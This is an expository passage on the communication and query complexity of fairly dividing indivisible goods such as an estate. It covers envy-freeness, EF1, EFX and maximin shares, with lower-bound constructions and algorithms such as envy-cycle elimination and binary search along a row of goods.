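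Second, χ is additive and its total is v(M), so χ(S) and χ(M∖S) sum to v(M). If χ(S) is at least v(M)/2, then so is v(S), by the first part. Conversely, suppose v(S) is at least v(M)/2. Then v(M∖S) is less than v(M)/2, because there is no split in which she values both bundles at v(M)/2 or more. By the first part, χ(M∖S) is also less than v(M)/2, so χ(S) is more than v(M)/2.

In the example, agent 1 is content exactly when she gets good 3. If agent 2 is content with goods 1 and 2, the agents have a proportional allocation. If those goods would give him only 60% of his share, Step 4 gives them to agent 1 and gives good 3 to agent 2. Agent 1 then gets 80% of her share, and no allocation does better. When no proportional allocation exists, exactly one agent falls short in every allocation, because if both fell short, swapping bundles would make both content.

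The protocol uses at most m + 1 numbers and one bundle. With 20 goods, it uses at most 21 numbers and 20 bits, while a full report may need 1,048,575 numbers. The flawed-bundle valuations from the counting argument need even less communication under this protocol, although some take at least 9,238 bits to report in full. An agent with such a valuation values any ten goods at 9 out of 10 or more, so she can name any split into two bundles of ten.

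Agents can manipulate step 4. Plaut and Roughgarden point out that agent 1 always does best to claim that her fraction is 0, as if anything below her full share were worthless. The protocol then guarantees her the full share. The theorem's bit count assumes honest agents, so a designer who expects strategic ones can't rely on the fallback.

### Minimal bundles

For EF, agent 1 sends bundles instead of marginals. A bundle is minimal for her if she is content with it but would not be if it lost any one good. Since extra goods never hurt, she is content with a bundle exactly when it contains a minimal one, so agent 2 needs only a list of her minimal bundles. He checks whether, for any bundle on the list, he would be content with the remaining goods. The method is correct whenever each agent is content with at least one side of every split, and the amount of communication depends on the list's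 length.

For subadditive agents and 1/2-EF, the list has one entry, a single good. Suppose no split has two sides that are both acceptable to agent 1, so in every split one side is worth more than twice the other. Take a minimal bundle S and a good g in it. Let x be the value of g alone, a the value of the rest of S, and b the value of the goods outside S.

- She is content with S, and so not with the goods outside it. Therefore v(S) > 2b. Since v(S) is at most a + x, it follows that a + x > 2b.
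- Without g she would not be content, so the other side plus g is worth more than 2a. Therefore b + x > 2a.

Adding the two inequalities gives 2x > a + b, and a + b is at least the value of all the goods except g. So g is worth more than half as much as all the other goods together, and she is content with it under 1/2-EF. That means she isn't content with the bundle of all the other goods, and her only minimal bundle is {g}.

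Agent 1 can therefore name the good, say the house. If agent 2 is content with everything else, the protocol ends. If he isn't, he also values the house at more than twice the rest, and no 1/2-EF allocation exists. The agents exchange two bundles and two numbers in total, including the information for the fallback.

The threshold of 2/3 for Prop follows from the same argument. If an agent's side is worth at least half of the other side to her, subadditivity implies that it is worth at least a third of v(M), which is two thirds of her proportional share. When the agents can't reach these targets, the best available allocation can depend on the standard. Suppose agent 1 values the house at 7, the car at 2 and both at 9, and agent 2 values the house at 4, the car at 1 and both at 4. Under EF, it is best to give agent 1 the car and agent 2 the house, because 2/7 is more than 1/4. Under Prop,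 it is best to do the reverse, because the car is worth half of agent 2's proportional share but only 44% of agent 1's.

For submodular agents and EF, Plaut and Roughgarden prove that agent 1 has fewer than 2(m + 1)^(8/(1−c)) minimal bundles if no split would leave her content whichever side she received. This is polynomial in m for any fixed c below 1. With her valuation scaled so that v(M) = 1, moving a good g out of a minimal bundle S to the other side changes her from content to not content only if g adds at least (1 − c)/2 either to the rest of S or to the goods outside S. But a bundle can contain at most 2/(1 − c) goods that each add this much to the rest of it, because with more, diminishing returns would push the bundle's value above 1. Plaut and Roughgarden link pairs of minimal bundles that share exactly one good and count the links where the shared good adds this much. Too many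 minimal bundles would require more of these links than the limit allows.

The bound describes asymptotic growth and is useless for an ordinary estate. At c = 0.9 the exponent is 80, so the bound exceeds the total number of bundles unless there are more than about 770 goods.

### Valuations that depend on half-size bundles

The hard cases all use valuations in which the interesting information is about bundles of exactly half the goods. With 20 goods there are 92,378 ways to split them into two sets of ten. For each of these splits, an agent prefers one of the halves, and any combination of preferences is possible. Plaut and Roughgarden build the preferences into a valuation of each class:

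| Bundle | Submodular | Subadditive | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 goods | 3 per good | 1 | 0 |
| Ten goods, the half she doesn't prefer | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten goods, the half she prefers | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 to 19 goods | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| All 20 goods | 30 | 3 | 1 |

The first column is submodular because the first nine goods add 3 each, the tenth adds 2 or 3, the eleventh adds 0 or 1, and later goods add nothing.

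An agent with fewer than ten goods envies the other, so an EF allocation has to give each agent ten goods, and each has to get the half they prefer. Such an allocation exists exactly when the agents prefer different halves in at least one of the 92,378 equal splits.

With 20 goods, each agent's preferences can be written as a string of 92,378 bits, and an EF allocation exists exactly when the two agents' strings differ. Without coin flips, determining whether they differ takes at least 92,378 bits of communication in the worst case. If the agents exchanged the same messages when both held string x as when both held a different string y, they would also exchange those messages when agent 1 held x and agent 2 held y, because what an agent sends depends only on her own string and the messages so far. The protocol would then report that no EF allocation exists when one does. So each of the 2^92,378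 strings needs its own sequence of messages, and some sequences have at least 92,378 bits. With 40 goods, the minimum is about 69 billion bits.

The same columns explain the thresholds for two agents. For submodular valuations, the wrong half is worth 29/30 of the right one. Any split that gives each agent ten goods is therefore 29/30-EF and proportional, and only exact envy-freeness is hard. As m grows, the hard region begins at c = 1 − 2/(3m), so it shrinks towards 1 but never disappears. This rules out a protocol whose communication is polynomial in both m and 1/(1 − c). For subadditive valuations, the wrong half is worth half as much as the right one, so c-EF is hard for every c above 1/2. The wrong half's value of 1 is also two thirds of the proportional share of 1.5, which gives the threshold of 2/3 for proportionality. For general valuations, the wrong half is worth nothing, so the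 problem is hard for every c above 0.

Plaut and Roughgarden do not treat XOS valuations separately. Submodular valuations are XOS, and XOS valuations are subadditive, so exact EF is hard for XOS agents and the easy subadditive cases are easy for them too. But the valuation in the subadditive column is not XOS. If it were, some additive list would have to total 3, and some nine goods on that list would total at least 1.35, more than the 1 they are worth. These theorems therefore leave c-EF between 1/2 and 1 unsettled for XOS agents.

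### Protocols that flip coins

The equality problem becomes easy if the agents can flip coins and accept a small chance of error. Both agents see the same random string of bits. Each counts the positions where the random string and their own string both contain a 1, and announces whether the count is odd or even. If the agents' strings are equal, the announcements always match. If the strings differ, the announcements differ with probability 1/2, so a few repetitions with fresh random strings will detect the difference with high probability.

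Plaut and Roughgarden turn this test into a protocol for finding fair allocations:

1. The agents number all the allocations, listing each split twice, once for each way of assigning the sides. For each allocation, agent 1 writes a 1 if she is content with her side, and agent 2 writes a 1 if he is not content with his.
2. They test whether their strings are equal. If so, no fair allocation exists.
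3. If not, they test the first halves of the strings, move to a half where there is a difference, and keep halving until they reach one position.

At that position, either both agents are content or neither is. If neither is, they swap bundles, and then both are content. With 20 goods there are 2^20 allocations, so the search takes 20 rounds of halving. A known method for binary search with unreliable answers keeps the total communication proportional to m. The protocol works for c-EF with every c up to 1, even for general valuations, and for c-Prop if valuations are subadditive.

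The protocol uses few bits, but each agent must already know her whole valuation, or have it in a computer, because a single announcement of "odd" or "even" can depend on her verdict on hundreds of thousands of allocations. An heir who is still working out how much she values the piano cannot make that announcement. Plaut and Roughgarden add that people may be wary of randomisation when the stakes are high, as in an inheritance or a divorce, which is one reason the deterministic table matters.

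Coin flips don't help with Prop when valuations are general. An agent may find neither half acceptable, so swapping the halves can't fix a split that both agents dislike. In the hard instance, each agent marks some of the 184,756 bundles of ten goods as worth 1 and the others as worth 0. A c-Prop allocation exists only if agent 1 has marked some bundle and agent 2 has marked its complement. To check this, the agents must determine whether two strings both have a 1 in the same position. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger, and later Razborov, proved that this "disjointness" problem requires communicating a number of bits proportional to the length of the strings, even with coin flips.

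### Three or more agents

With three agents, the disjointness problem arises again for EF, even when valuations are submodular. Suppose an estate consists of a house and 20 smaller goods. Agent 3 wants only the house. Agents 1 and 2 each value any bundle that contains the house at 10. Without the house, a set of up to nine smaller goods is worth c per good to each of them, a set of ten is worth 10c if that agent has marked it and 9.5c if not, and any larger set is worth 10c.

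Agent 3 must get the house, because otherwise she has nothing of value and envies whoever got it. Agents 1 and 2 then compare their own bundles with a house worth 10, so c-EF requires each of their bundles to be worth at least 10c. Each of them needs at least ten smaller goods to reach that value, and there are only 20, so each must get a set of ten that they have marked. Deciding whether this is possible is the disjointness problem with 184,756 positions.

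With two agents, each can always accept the better side of a split. Here, agents 1 and 2 may each find both sides unacceptable, because they compare them with a good that neither can have. Each additional agent wants only one extra good of their own, so the argument extends to any number of agents. Only agents 1 and 2 have private information, so the result holds whether agents communicate in pairs or broadcast to everyone. Replacing c with c/n in the valuations gives the same result for Prop.

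Lowering c does not make the task easier, because the construction scales down the value of the smaller goods to match. But the theorem is about deciding whether the agents can reach c exactly. In this instance, giving agent 3 the house and the others ten goods each produces a 0.95c-EF allocation without any communication, and the loss shrinks as the number of goods grows. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a low-communication protocol that gets three submodular agents close to the best fraction they could reach.

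The jump in difficulty from two agents to three is specific to fairness, since Nisan and Segal had already shown that maximising welfare takes exponential communication even for two agents with submodular valuations.

### Maximin shares

Plaut and Roughgarden also prove two lower bounds for maximin shares, both of which hold for two agents even with randomized protocols. For general valuations, finding a c-MMS allocation or showing that none exists is hard for every c above 0. The proof adds four goods to a hard proportionality instance. Agent 1 can get her full share from the new goods {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and agent 2 can get his from {1, 3} or {2, 4}. Each of her pairs overlaps with each of his, so if one agent takes such a pair, the other gets no value. Both can get positive value only if she takes {1, 4} and he takes {2, 3}, and then whether they reach c-MMS depends on how they divide the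 original goods.

For submodular valuations, it is hard to guarantee each agent the exact maximin share. The instance reuses the values 29 and 30 for bundles of ten. Each agent has one split in which both halves are worth 30, so each has a maximin share of 30. But the halves of agent 1's split are worth only 29 to agent 2, and vice versa, so cut and choose fails. Any other bundle of ten can be worth 29 or 30 to either agent, and the agents again face the disjointness problem.

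The submodular bound does not apply to slightly lower targets. *Fair and Truthful Allocations Under Leveled Valuations* (2024) proves that two submodular agents always have a 2/3-MMS allocation, up from the 1/3 that Plaut and Roughgarden could cite. The proof starts from each agent's best split. Overlapping the two splits produces four blocks of goods, and some way of pairing the blocks works for both agents. The agents can therefore find the allocation by exchanging their splits and then stating which pairs of blocks they accept, which takes about 50 bits for 20 goods. For up to four subadditive agents, *Maximin Share Guarantees for Few Agents with Subadditive Valuations* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2025) proves that a 1/2-MMS allocation always exists and that no higher fraction is possible in general.

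### When a fair allocation does exist

Finding a fair allocation that is promised to exist takes almost as much communication as also deciding whether one exists. Suppose a protocol finds a fair allocation within a fixed number of bits whenever one exists, but guarantees nothing otherwise. The agents can run it on any valuations, stop it if it exceeds that number, and then each report whether the resulting allocation is fair to them. If the protocol exceeds the limit or any agent reports that the allocation is unfair, no fair allocation exists. This check adds only one bit per agent, plus the bits to announce the allocation.

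For the equality problem, suppose two parties know that their strings differ and must agree on a position where they do. *Tight Bounds for Lp Samplers, Finding Duplicates in Streams, and Related Problems* (2010) reports Tardos and Zwick's result that, without coin flips, this takes at least one bit more than the length of the strings. For 20 goods and two submodular agents who know that an EF allocation exists, the lower bound is 92,379 bits.

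Much of the difficulty arises because, for some valuations, exactly fair allocations are rare or don't exist. EF1 allocations always exist, and Plaut and Roughgarden note that agents can find one with polynomial communication even for general valuations.

A fair division problem can require many value queries even when it requires little communication. *Fairly Allocating Many Goods with Few Queries* considers two agents with the same monotone valuation, who have an EF allocation only if they can split the goods into two bundles of equal value. With 20 goods, a deterministic procedure needs at least 184,756 value queries in the worst case to determine whether such a split exists. An earlier paper, Plaut and Roughgarden's *Almost Envy-Freeness with General Valuations* (2017), proves that finding an EFX allocation can take exponentially many value queries even for two agents with identical submodular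 valuations. In both cases, as with EF1, agents who know that they share a valuation need at most m bits of communication, because one of them can announce the answer.

### Worst cases and shuffled goods

The worst case accounts for much more of the hardness. If each agent's preference in each split of the half-size valuations were an independent coin toss, the agents would disagree on about 46,000 of the 92,378 splits, and each disagreement would give an EF allocation. They could go through the splits in any order, each saying which half they prefer, and would need only two on average. The exponential bound comes from pairs of agents who agree on every split, or almost every one.

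Benadè, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *On the Existence of Envy-Free Allocations Beyond Additive Valuations*, turn this observation into a theorem. An adversary picks any valuation for each of two agents, even one where extra goods lower the value of a bundle. The names of the goods are then shuffled at random, separately for each agent. If m is even, an EF allocation exists with probability at least 1 − 1/(m/2 + 1), which is 10/11 for 20 goods and 50/51 for 100. It can fail to exist only if, after the shuffle, both agents prefer the same half in every equal split. Benadè and colleagues bound the chance of this by counting the shuffles that leave a pattern of preferences unchanged. Their bound on the failure probability is of the right order, because two agents who each want just one good want the same one with probability 1/m, or 5% for 20 goods.

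For three or more agents, Benadè and colleagues left the question open, even for submodular valuations. Manurangsi (2026) settled it in *Envy-Free Allocations for Random Non-Additive Valuations*, proving that if n divides m, the probability that no EF allocation exists is at most 30n²/m^(1/180), which goes to 0 as m grows. For three agents, this bound drops below one half only at about 10^492 goods, though Manurangsi did not try to optimise the exponent.

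The theorem is about existence, but its proof also gives a protocol that needs little communication. The proof fixes a list of allocations into equal-sized bundles before the shuffle and shows that, with high probability, at least one of them gives every agent a bundle from the very top of her ranking and the others bundles from further down. The list depends only on n and m, and for a fixed number of agents its length is polynomial in m. For three agents it grows only as about m^0.31. Each agent can therefore send one bit per allocation on the list, saying whether she is envy-free, and with high probability they will all approve the same one. If no allocation on the list works, that does not prove that no EF allocation exists.

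These results depend on the separate shuffles, which make the agents' tastes independent. In the hard instance with three agents, all three want the same house, and shuffling would usually leave them wanting different goods. Heirs often do want the same house, and their rankings of the other goods may also be similar when everyone knows roughly what things would sell for. Independence is a more reasonable assumption for books or furniture that people choose by taste. Even when heirs agree, they can send short descriptions of their valuations if such descriptions exist, so the exponential bounds apply only to agents whose preferences are both closely aligned and too irregular to summarise.

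## Query-counting algorithms for fairness that can always be met

Lipton, Markakis, Mossel and Saberi proved in 2004 that an EF1 allocation always exists for monotone valuations, so a procedure that aims for EF1 never has to rule out allocations one by one. Their proof also gives a method for finding EF1 allocations, which researchers now call envy-cycle elimination.

### Envy-cycle elimination

The procedure places the goods one at a time, in any order:

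1. Draw an arrow from each agent to every agent whose bundle she prefers to her own.
2. If some arrows form a closed loop, each agent in the loop takes the bundle that her arrow points to. Redraw the arrows, and repeat until no loop remains.
3. Some agent now has no arrow pointing at her. Add the next good to her bundle and return to step 1.

Step 2 always ends, because every agent in a loop moves to a bundle she likes better. Dupré la Tour and Igarashi show that this step takes at most n(n − 1)/2 exchanges per good. Step 3 always finds an agent with no arrow pointing at her. If there were no such agent, one could follow the arrows backwards until some agent came up twice, which would make a loop, and step 2 leaves none.

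The result is EF1 because, just before a bundle received its last good, every agent valued her own bundle at least as much as that one. The value of her own bundle never falls afterwards, since she only gains goods or swaps for a bundle she prefers. Removing that last good therefore ends any envy that remains. The argument assumes only that extra goods never lower a bundle's value, so it covers complements as well as substitutes.

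Suppose the heir with the refrigerators also values a desk at 250, on top of whatever else she has. Her brother has a use for both refrigerators, at 250 each, and values the desk at 150 and the piano at 100. A run could go like this:

| Good placed | Bundle it joins | Heir's value for the enlarged bundle | Brother's value for it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator 1 | heir's, empty | 300 | 250 | he envies her |
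| Piano | brother's, empty | 500 | 100 | each envies the other, so they swap |
| Refrigerator 2 | brother's, refrigerator 1 | 300 | 500 | no envy |
| Desk | brother's, both refrigerators | 550 | 650 | she envies him |

In the third row, a direct question about the two refrigerators gives the heir's true value of 300, so the procedure doesn't mistake her for envious. She ends up with the piano, which is worth 500 to her. She prefers his bundle, which is worth 550 to her, but only 300 without the desk.

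Only one bundle grows at each step, so each agent answers one value query per good. The run above took eight queries, while two full reports would have contained 30 numbers. *Fairly Allocating Many Goods with Few Queries* notes that the procedure needs at most nm value queries. For the ten siblings and their 1,400 goods, this limit is 14,000, the same as the number of values in their additive reports. Achieving EF1 for any monotone valuations therefore takes no more queries than collecting additive reports.

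These questions are harder than those in an additive report, which cover only single goods. Late in this procedure, a sibling has to put a figure on bundles of around 140 goods, and she has to stay available for 1,400 rounds. She could avoid giving figures by ranking the ten bundles by preference. Each time a bundle grows, she would need at most four comparisons to find its new place.

Some kinds of valuation require far fewer queries. If each agent uses only k different values for bundles, such as "very interested", "somewhat interested" and "not interested", the procedure can allocate a long run of goods at once and use binary search to find the next good that changes anyone's answer. This takes O(n³k log m) queries, meaning at most a constant times n³k log m. If a bundle with more goods is never worth less than one with fewer, O(n²) queries are enough for any number of goods. The half-size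 valuations that made exact envy-freeness exponentially hard are of this kind. With 20 goods and two such agents, any split into two bundles of ten is EF1, so no queries are needed.

### Binary search along a row of goods

Two agents can do much better than 2m queries, even with general valuations. *Fairly Allocating Many Goods with Few Queries* adapts cut and choose as follows:

1. Put the goods in a row, in any order.
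2. Find the rightmost good g for which agent 1 values the goods to the left of g no more than g together with the goods to its right.
3. Add g to whichever side, left or right, agent 1 values less without it.
4. Agent 2 takes the side he prefers, and agent 1 gets the other.

As g moves right, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so agent 1's answer changes from yes to no only once, and binary search finds that point. If agent 1 gets the side containing g, she has no envy, because g was the last good for which she answered yes. If she gets the other side, removing g from her rival's bundle leaves goods she values no more than her own.

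With 1,400 goods, the search takes 11 comparisons, agent 1 makes one more to place g, and agent 2 makes one to choose. So 13 comparisons, or 26 value queries, are enough, whereas two additive reports would contain 2,800 numbers. Every bundle the agents compare is an unbroken stretch of the row, which the paper argues is easier for them to value than a scattered set such as goods 1, 3, 6, 7 and 10. For example, if the row follows the rooms of a house, an heir compares everything up to the study with everything after it.

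No deterministic procedure can do much better than this. Suppose two agents both value the same two goods at 1 each and the rest at 0. An allocation is EF1 only if the two valuable goods go to different agents. An adversary answers the value queries without deciding in advance which goods are valuable. It keeps a list of candidates, which at first contains all the goods. When the procedure asks about a bundle that contains at least half of the candidates, the adversary answers 2 and keeps only the candidates inside the bundle. Otherwise it answers 0 and keeps only those outside.

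Each answer rules out at most half of the candidates. While more than two are left, any allocation gives two of them to the same agent, and those could be the valuable pair. The procedure must therefore continue until only two candidates remain, which takes at least log₂(m/2) queries, or ten for 1,400 goods. With n agents, split into pairs that each value their own two goods, the same argument gives a lower bound of order n log m if m is sufficiently larger than n.

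Three agents with additive valuations can also reach EF1 in O(log m) queries, by a method based on the Selfridge–Conway procedure for envy-free cake cutting. Agent 1 divides the row into three bundles, any of which she could accept. If agents 2 and 3 have different favourites, they take them and the procedure ends. If both want the same bundle, agent 2 trims it until it is worth less to her than her second choice, and the agents share out the trimmed goods separately. She could trim a cake to make the two pieces exactly equal, but the last indivisible good she trims may be the most valuable in the bundle, and losing it can leave her with more envy than EF1 allows. The EF1 method therefore uses binary search to find up to three such goods and gives them to different agents.

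For three agents with general valuations, *Fairly Allocating Many Goods with Few Queries* adapts a moving-knife method from cake-cutting and uses O(log² m) queries. It left the case of four additive agents open. Envy-free cake-cutting protocols are already complicated for four people, and the paper noted that this case might need more than logarithmically many queries.

### Comparisons without numbers

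*Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Comparison-Based Queries* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2024) asks agents to compare bundles instead of stating numerical values. It finds EF1 allocations with O(log m) comparisons for up to three agents with additive valuations, and with O(n² log m) for any number of agents who share one additive valuation. The identical-valuation algorithm starts with n empty bundles. In each round it splits the unplaced goods into n groups of nearly equal size, considers adding one group to each bundle, and finds which enlarged bundle would be worth least. It keeps only that addition. Because the enlarged bundles are disjoint, the least valuable one is worth at most 1/n of the total. Each round places about 1/n of the remaining goods, so fewer than n goods are left after about n log m rounds, and a short final phase allocates those.

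Comparisons between bundles cannot always determine whether a bundle is a proportional share. Suppose three agents value three goods at 0, x and 1, where x is between 0 and 1. Any two bundles compare the same way whatever x is, but the middle good is a proportional share only if x is at least 1/2. Bu and colleagues instead use a test that answers "yes" only if the bundle satisfies PROP1 and "no" only if it is worth less than 1/n of the total. Many bundles meet both conditions, and for those either answer is acceptable. With this test they find an allocation that is PROP1 and gives every additive agent at least half of her maximin share, using O(n⁴ log m) comparisons. Yamagata and Sumita later reduced this to O(n³ log m).

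Algorithms that only ask agents for comparisons can do almost as well as algorithms that use numerical values. For chores, which are tasks that agents want to avoid, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison-Based Fair Division of Indivisible Chores* that O(log m) comparisons are enough, when the number of agents is fixed, to get arbitrarily close to the best maximin-share guarantee known for algorithms given every agent's exact costs.

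Verifying that an allocation is EF1 can take more comparisons than finding an EF1 allocation. Lin and colleagues prove that even for two agents with the same additive valuation, a deterministic procedure may need about m comparisons to verify that a given allocation of m goods is EF1, while 13 are enough to find an EF1 allocation of 1,400 goods. Cut and choose identifies the good whose removal ends the envy, but a procedure that only checks a given allocation is not told which good in the envied bundle that is.

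### Any fixed number of additive agents

Two papers in November 2026 settled the case of four or more additive agents. Lin and colleagues use O(n⁸ log m) comparisons, which matches the lower bound's dependence on m for every fixed n. They explain the method for unwanted tasks and then adapt it to goods. They first set aside the few items large enough to cause sudden jumps in preference, and divide the rest into n − 1 bundles that every agent finds nearly equal. Then they move items bit by bit into an initially empty nth bundle. A topological theorem by Meunier and Su implies that at some point in this process the n bundles can be assigned so that the allocation is EF1. The algorithm searches for that point by discarding a constant fraction of the possible positions in each round. According to Dupré la Tour and Igarashi, a straightforward implementation would take m^O(n) time, which is infeasible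 for ten siblings and 1,400 goods.

Dupré la Tour and Igarashi's own algorithm uses O(n⁵ log² m) value queries, and its running time is polynomial in both n and m. They found the proofs with help from ChatGPT Astra and then simplified them. Their idea is to start envy-cycle elimination from large bundles prepared in advance, so that only a few goods are left to place one by one. The danger is that an agent may envy one of the prepared bundles by far more than one good. The algorithm prevents this as follows:

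1. Choose a small "core" of valuable goods. For each agent in turn, find n + 1 of them by splitting the goods in half, asking her for the value of each half, and continuing with the better one until a single good remains.
2. Divide the other goods, R, into n bundles that all agents value exactly equally, pretending for now that goods can be cut into shares.
3. Take out the goods that this division cuts. There are at most n(n − 1) of them. The uncut goods form n starting bundles.
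4. Add the core goods and the cut goods to the starting bundles by envy-cycle elimination.
5. If nobody envies a starting bundle that received no goods in step 4, stop. Otherwise, pick an agent who does, move the cut good that she values most into the core, and return to step 2.

Step 2 uses most of the queries. The algorithm first treats R as one block, shared equally among the n bundles. It then halves every block that several bundles share, asks each agent for the values of the halves, and adjusts the shares so that few blocks remain shared. Suppose there are two agents and three shared blocks, worth 4, 2 and 2 to agent 1 and 2, 2 and 4 to agent 2. Each bundle starts with half of every block and is worth 4 to both agents. If the first bundle instead gets two thirds of the first block, none of the second and two thirds of the third, both bundles are still worth 4 to each agent. The second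 block now belongs wholly to the second bundle, so the algorithm never has to ask about its contents.

Such an adjustment exists whenever more than n(n − 1) blocks are shared, because keeping every agent's value for every bundle fixed imposes only n(n − 1) equations. After about log₂ m halvings, the shared blocks are single goods. Step 4 needs no further questions, because valuations are additive and earlier answers already give every agent's value for each starting bundle and each good to be added.

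If the algorithm stops, the allocation is EF1. Bundles that received a good in step 4 meet the condition by the usual argument about the last good, and nobody envies the others. The algorithm can't run for long, because each failure reveals a valuable cut good. Suppose an agent envies a starting bundle that received nothing. That bundle is worth at most 1/n of R to her, so her own is worth less than that. Every bundle that grew is worth at most as much to her as her own once its last good is removed. Summing over all n bundles, she values all the goods at less than R plus those last goods, of which there are at most n − 1. The core is therefore worth less to her than those last goods. This would be impossible if they all came from the core, and at least one of them must be a cut good worth more than 1/n of what remains of the core without its n best goods.

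That remainder at least doubles in value for an agent each time her envy adds 2n goods to the core. Step 1 guarantees that it starts with at least 1/(2m) of R's value, so it can double only about log₂ 2m times. There are therefore O(n² log m) rounds, each taking O(n³ log m) queries.

The bound improves on full reports only when m is very large. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the bound for four agents would fall below the 4m numbers in their additive reports only with more than 65,536 goods, and the proof's constant is larger than 1. A run that succeeds early can use far fewer queries than the bound. With four agents and 1,400 goods, the algorithm needs at most 1,644 value queries if the first round succeeds, compared with 5,600 numbers in full reports. With ten siblings and the same goods, a single round may already take almost 20,000 queries, so reporting all 14,000 values is safer.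 A designer can limit the number of wasted queries by asking for the value of every good after a few failed rounds.

The argument relies on additivity to compute the value of shared blocks and to add up the bundles after a failure. Dupré la Tour and Igarashi say that extending it to richer valuations would take new ideas. The table lists the number of queries known to be enough for EF1, up to constant factors.

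| Agents | Valuations | Queries for EF1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | general | log m |
| Three | additive | log m |
| Three | general | log² m, value queries |
| n | the same additive valuation for all | n² log m, comparisons |
| n | additive | n⁵ log² m value queries, or n⁸ log m comparisons |
| n | general | nm, value queries |

For four or more agents with general valuations, envy-cycle elimination, which uses nm queries, remains the benchmark. Additive valuations therefore have a large advantage in query count when there are few agents and very many goods, but none for an estate that ten siblings might divide.

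### EFX

Finding an EFX allocation takes many more queries than finding an EF1 allocation, even for two agents with the same additive valuation. *Fairly Allocating Many Goods with Few Queries* proves that EFX in this case requires at least (m − 1)/2 value queries when the number of goods, m, is odd, or 700 queries for 1,401 goods.

The adversary in this proof answers every query with the number of goods in the bundle, as if each good were worth 1. Suppose a procedure stops after 699 queries or fewer. If it gives one agent fewer than 700 goods, the allocation isn't EFX when every good is worth 1. If it gives the agents 700 and 701 goods, the adversary fixes each value in the smaller bundle at 1 and the total of the larger one at 701. The answers and this total give at most 700 equations for the 701 values in the larger bundle, so one of those goods can be worth slightly less than 1 without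 changing the answers or the total. Without that good, the larger bundle is worth more than the smaller bundle's 700, so the allocation isn't EFX.

The linear bound is tight for two additive agents, because they can report their m values. For two submodular agents with the same valuation, Plaut and Roughgarden prove an exponential lower bound on the number of queries, which Lin and colleagues note holds even for randomised procedures. The valuations in that proof never rank a smaller bundle above a larger one, so the two agents would need at most a few queries to reach EF1.

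Suksompong partly explained the gap. When two agents have monotone valuations, the number of EF1 allocations is always exponential in m, but there may be only two EFX allocations, however many goods there are. With three or more agents and richer valuations, there is also the question of whether an EFX allocation exists.

### Maximin shares for submodular agents

An EF1 allocation can give an agent much less than her maximin share. *Simultaneous EF1 and approximate MMS allocations for submodular valuations* (Feige and Fine, 2026) gives an example. In its ten-agent case, all agents have the same additive valuation, with nine goods worth 10 each and ten worth 1 each. Everyone's maximin share is 10, since one bundle can hold all the small goods. If envy-cycle elimination allocates the small goods first, each agent gets one. Nine agents then also get a large good, and the tenth ends up with 1.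 The allocation is EF1 because removing the large good from another agent's bundle ends her envy of that agent.

For subadditive agents, an EF1 allocation always gives each agent at least 1/n of her maximin share. Suppose we remove one good from each of the other n − 1 bundles to end her envy. Her maximin partition has n parts, so at least one part contains none of the removed goods. That part is worth at least her maximin share and at most as much as all the remaining goods together, which by subadditivity are worth at most n times her own bundle.

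The additive example is easily fixed by letting each agent choose her first good. Nine agents take the large goods, and the tenth collects the small ones. With submodular agents, later goods can also cause trouble. Suppose 100 goods lie in ten rows of ten, and agent 1 wants only one good from each row. Her maximin share is 10. If each of the other agents cares mainly about one row of their own, giving every agent one row can be exactly envy-free while leaving agent 1 with a value of only about 1. Letting agents pick greedily throughout can lead to the same bad outcome.

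In Feige and Fine's algorithm, agents make their first choices greedily, and envy-cycle elimination then places the remaining goods in random order. The random order makes a bundle very unlikely to fill up with goods from one row. They prove that with positive probability every submodular agent gets at least 0.142 of her maximin share, so an allocation that achieves both this and EF1 always exists. With high probability, the algorithm finds an EF1 allocation with a slightly lower fraction. It uses only comparisons between disjoint bundles and runs in polynomial time.

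Since 1/7 is about 0.143, plain EF1 already guarantees as much for seven or fewer agents, and the theorem improves on it only for eight or more. For very large groups the guaranteed fraction can rise towards 0.22, provided that enough first choices are worth less than that to the agent in question. The proof tracks the sum of one agent's values for all n bundles. This sum is easier to analyse than the value of her own bundle because every good contributes to it, and the envy guarantee converts it into a lower bound on the value of her own bundle.

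### Counting bits

Protocols that let agents send any messages, not just answers to set questions, can need very few bits. *Low communication protocols for fair allocation of indivisible goods* (Feige, 2024) considers additive agents and a benchmark called the truncated proportional share. This share starts at 1/n of an agent's total value. If a single good is worth more than that, the calculation removes that good and one agent, then repeats for the rest. In the five-good instance with three agents, agent 1's first good is worth 15 to her, more than a third of her total of 28, so her truncated share is half of the remaining 13, or 6.5. The truncated share is never lower than the maximin share, which for her is 6.

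His randomised protocol finds an allocation that is PROP1 and gives every agent at least n/(2n − 1) of this truncated share, which is three fifths for three agents. Each agent sends O(log m) bits on average. Spliddit accepts whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, so one entry takes about ten bits, and log₂ 1,400 is also about ten. Each agent therefore sends the equivalent of a constant number of entries on average, compared with 1,400 for a full report. A deterministic version uses O(log m · log n) bits per agent on average.

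Small changes to the target or the class move the count a good deal:

- If each agent wants only one good, an allocation that gives everyone the maximin share takes a constant number of bits per agent, and EF1 takes about log n.
- If every good is worth 0 or 1, the maximin share takes about log(m/n) bits per agent.
- If every good takes one of two other fixed values, such as 1 and 3, it can take at least about m/n bits per agent.

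For additive agents, the lower bound of m/n also holds for a share derived from EFX, defined as the least an agent could hold in any allocation that satisfies EFX from her point of view. For EF1 with additive agents, Feige noted an upper bound of O(m log m) bits. Since every comparison is one bit, Lin and colleagues' algorithm lowers this to O(n⁸ log m), a large improvement when n is fixed and m is huge.

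### Rankings and a few numbers

Many people find it easier to rank goods than to assign them values. For additive agents, rankings are enough to achieve EF1. In the round-robin procedure, agents take turns picking their favourite remaining good. Each agent likes her pick in any round at least as much as anything another agent picks in the next round, so removing the other agent's first pick eliminates any envy.

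This fails when goods are substitutes. Suppose an heir values three refrigerators at 300 each but only 300 together, and three chairs at 200 each. She takes the refrigerators because she ranks them higher, and her brother gets the chairs. She values his bundle at 600, and at 400 even without one chair, so the allocation isn't EF1.

An agent needs at least about 12,600 pairwise comparisons in the worst case to rank 1,400 goods, far more than the methods based on binary search need when there are two or three agents.

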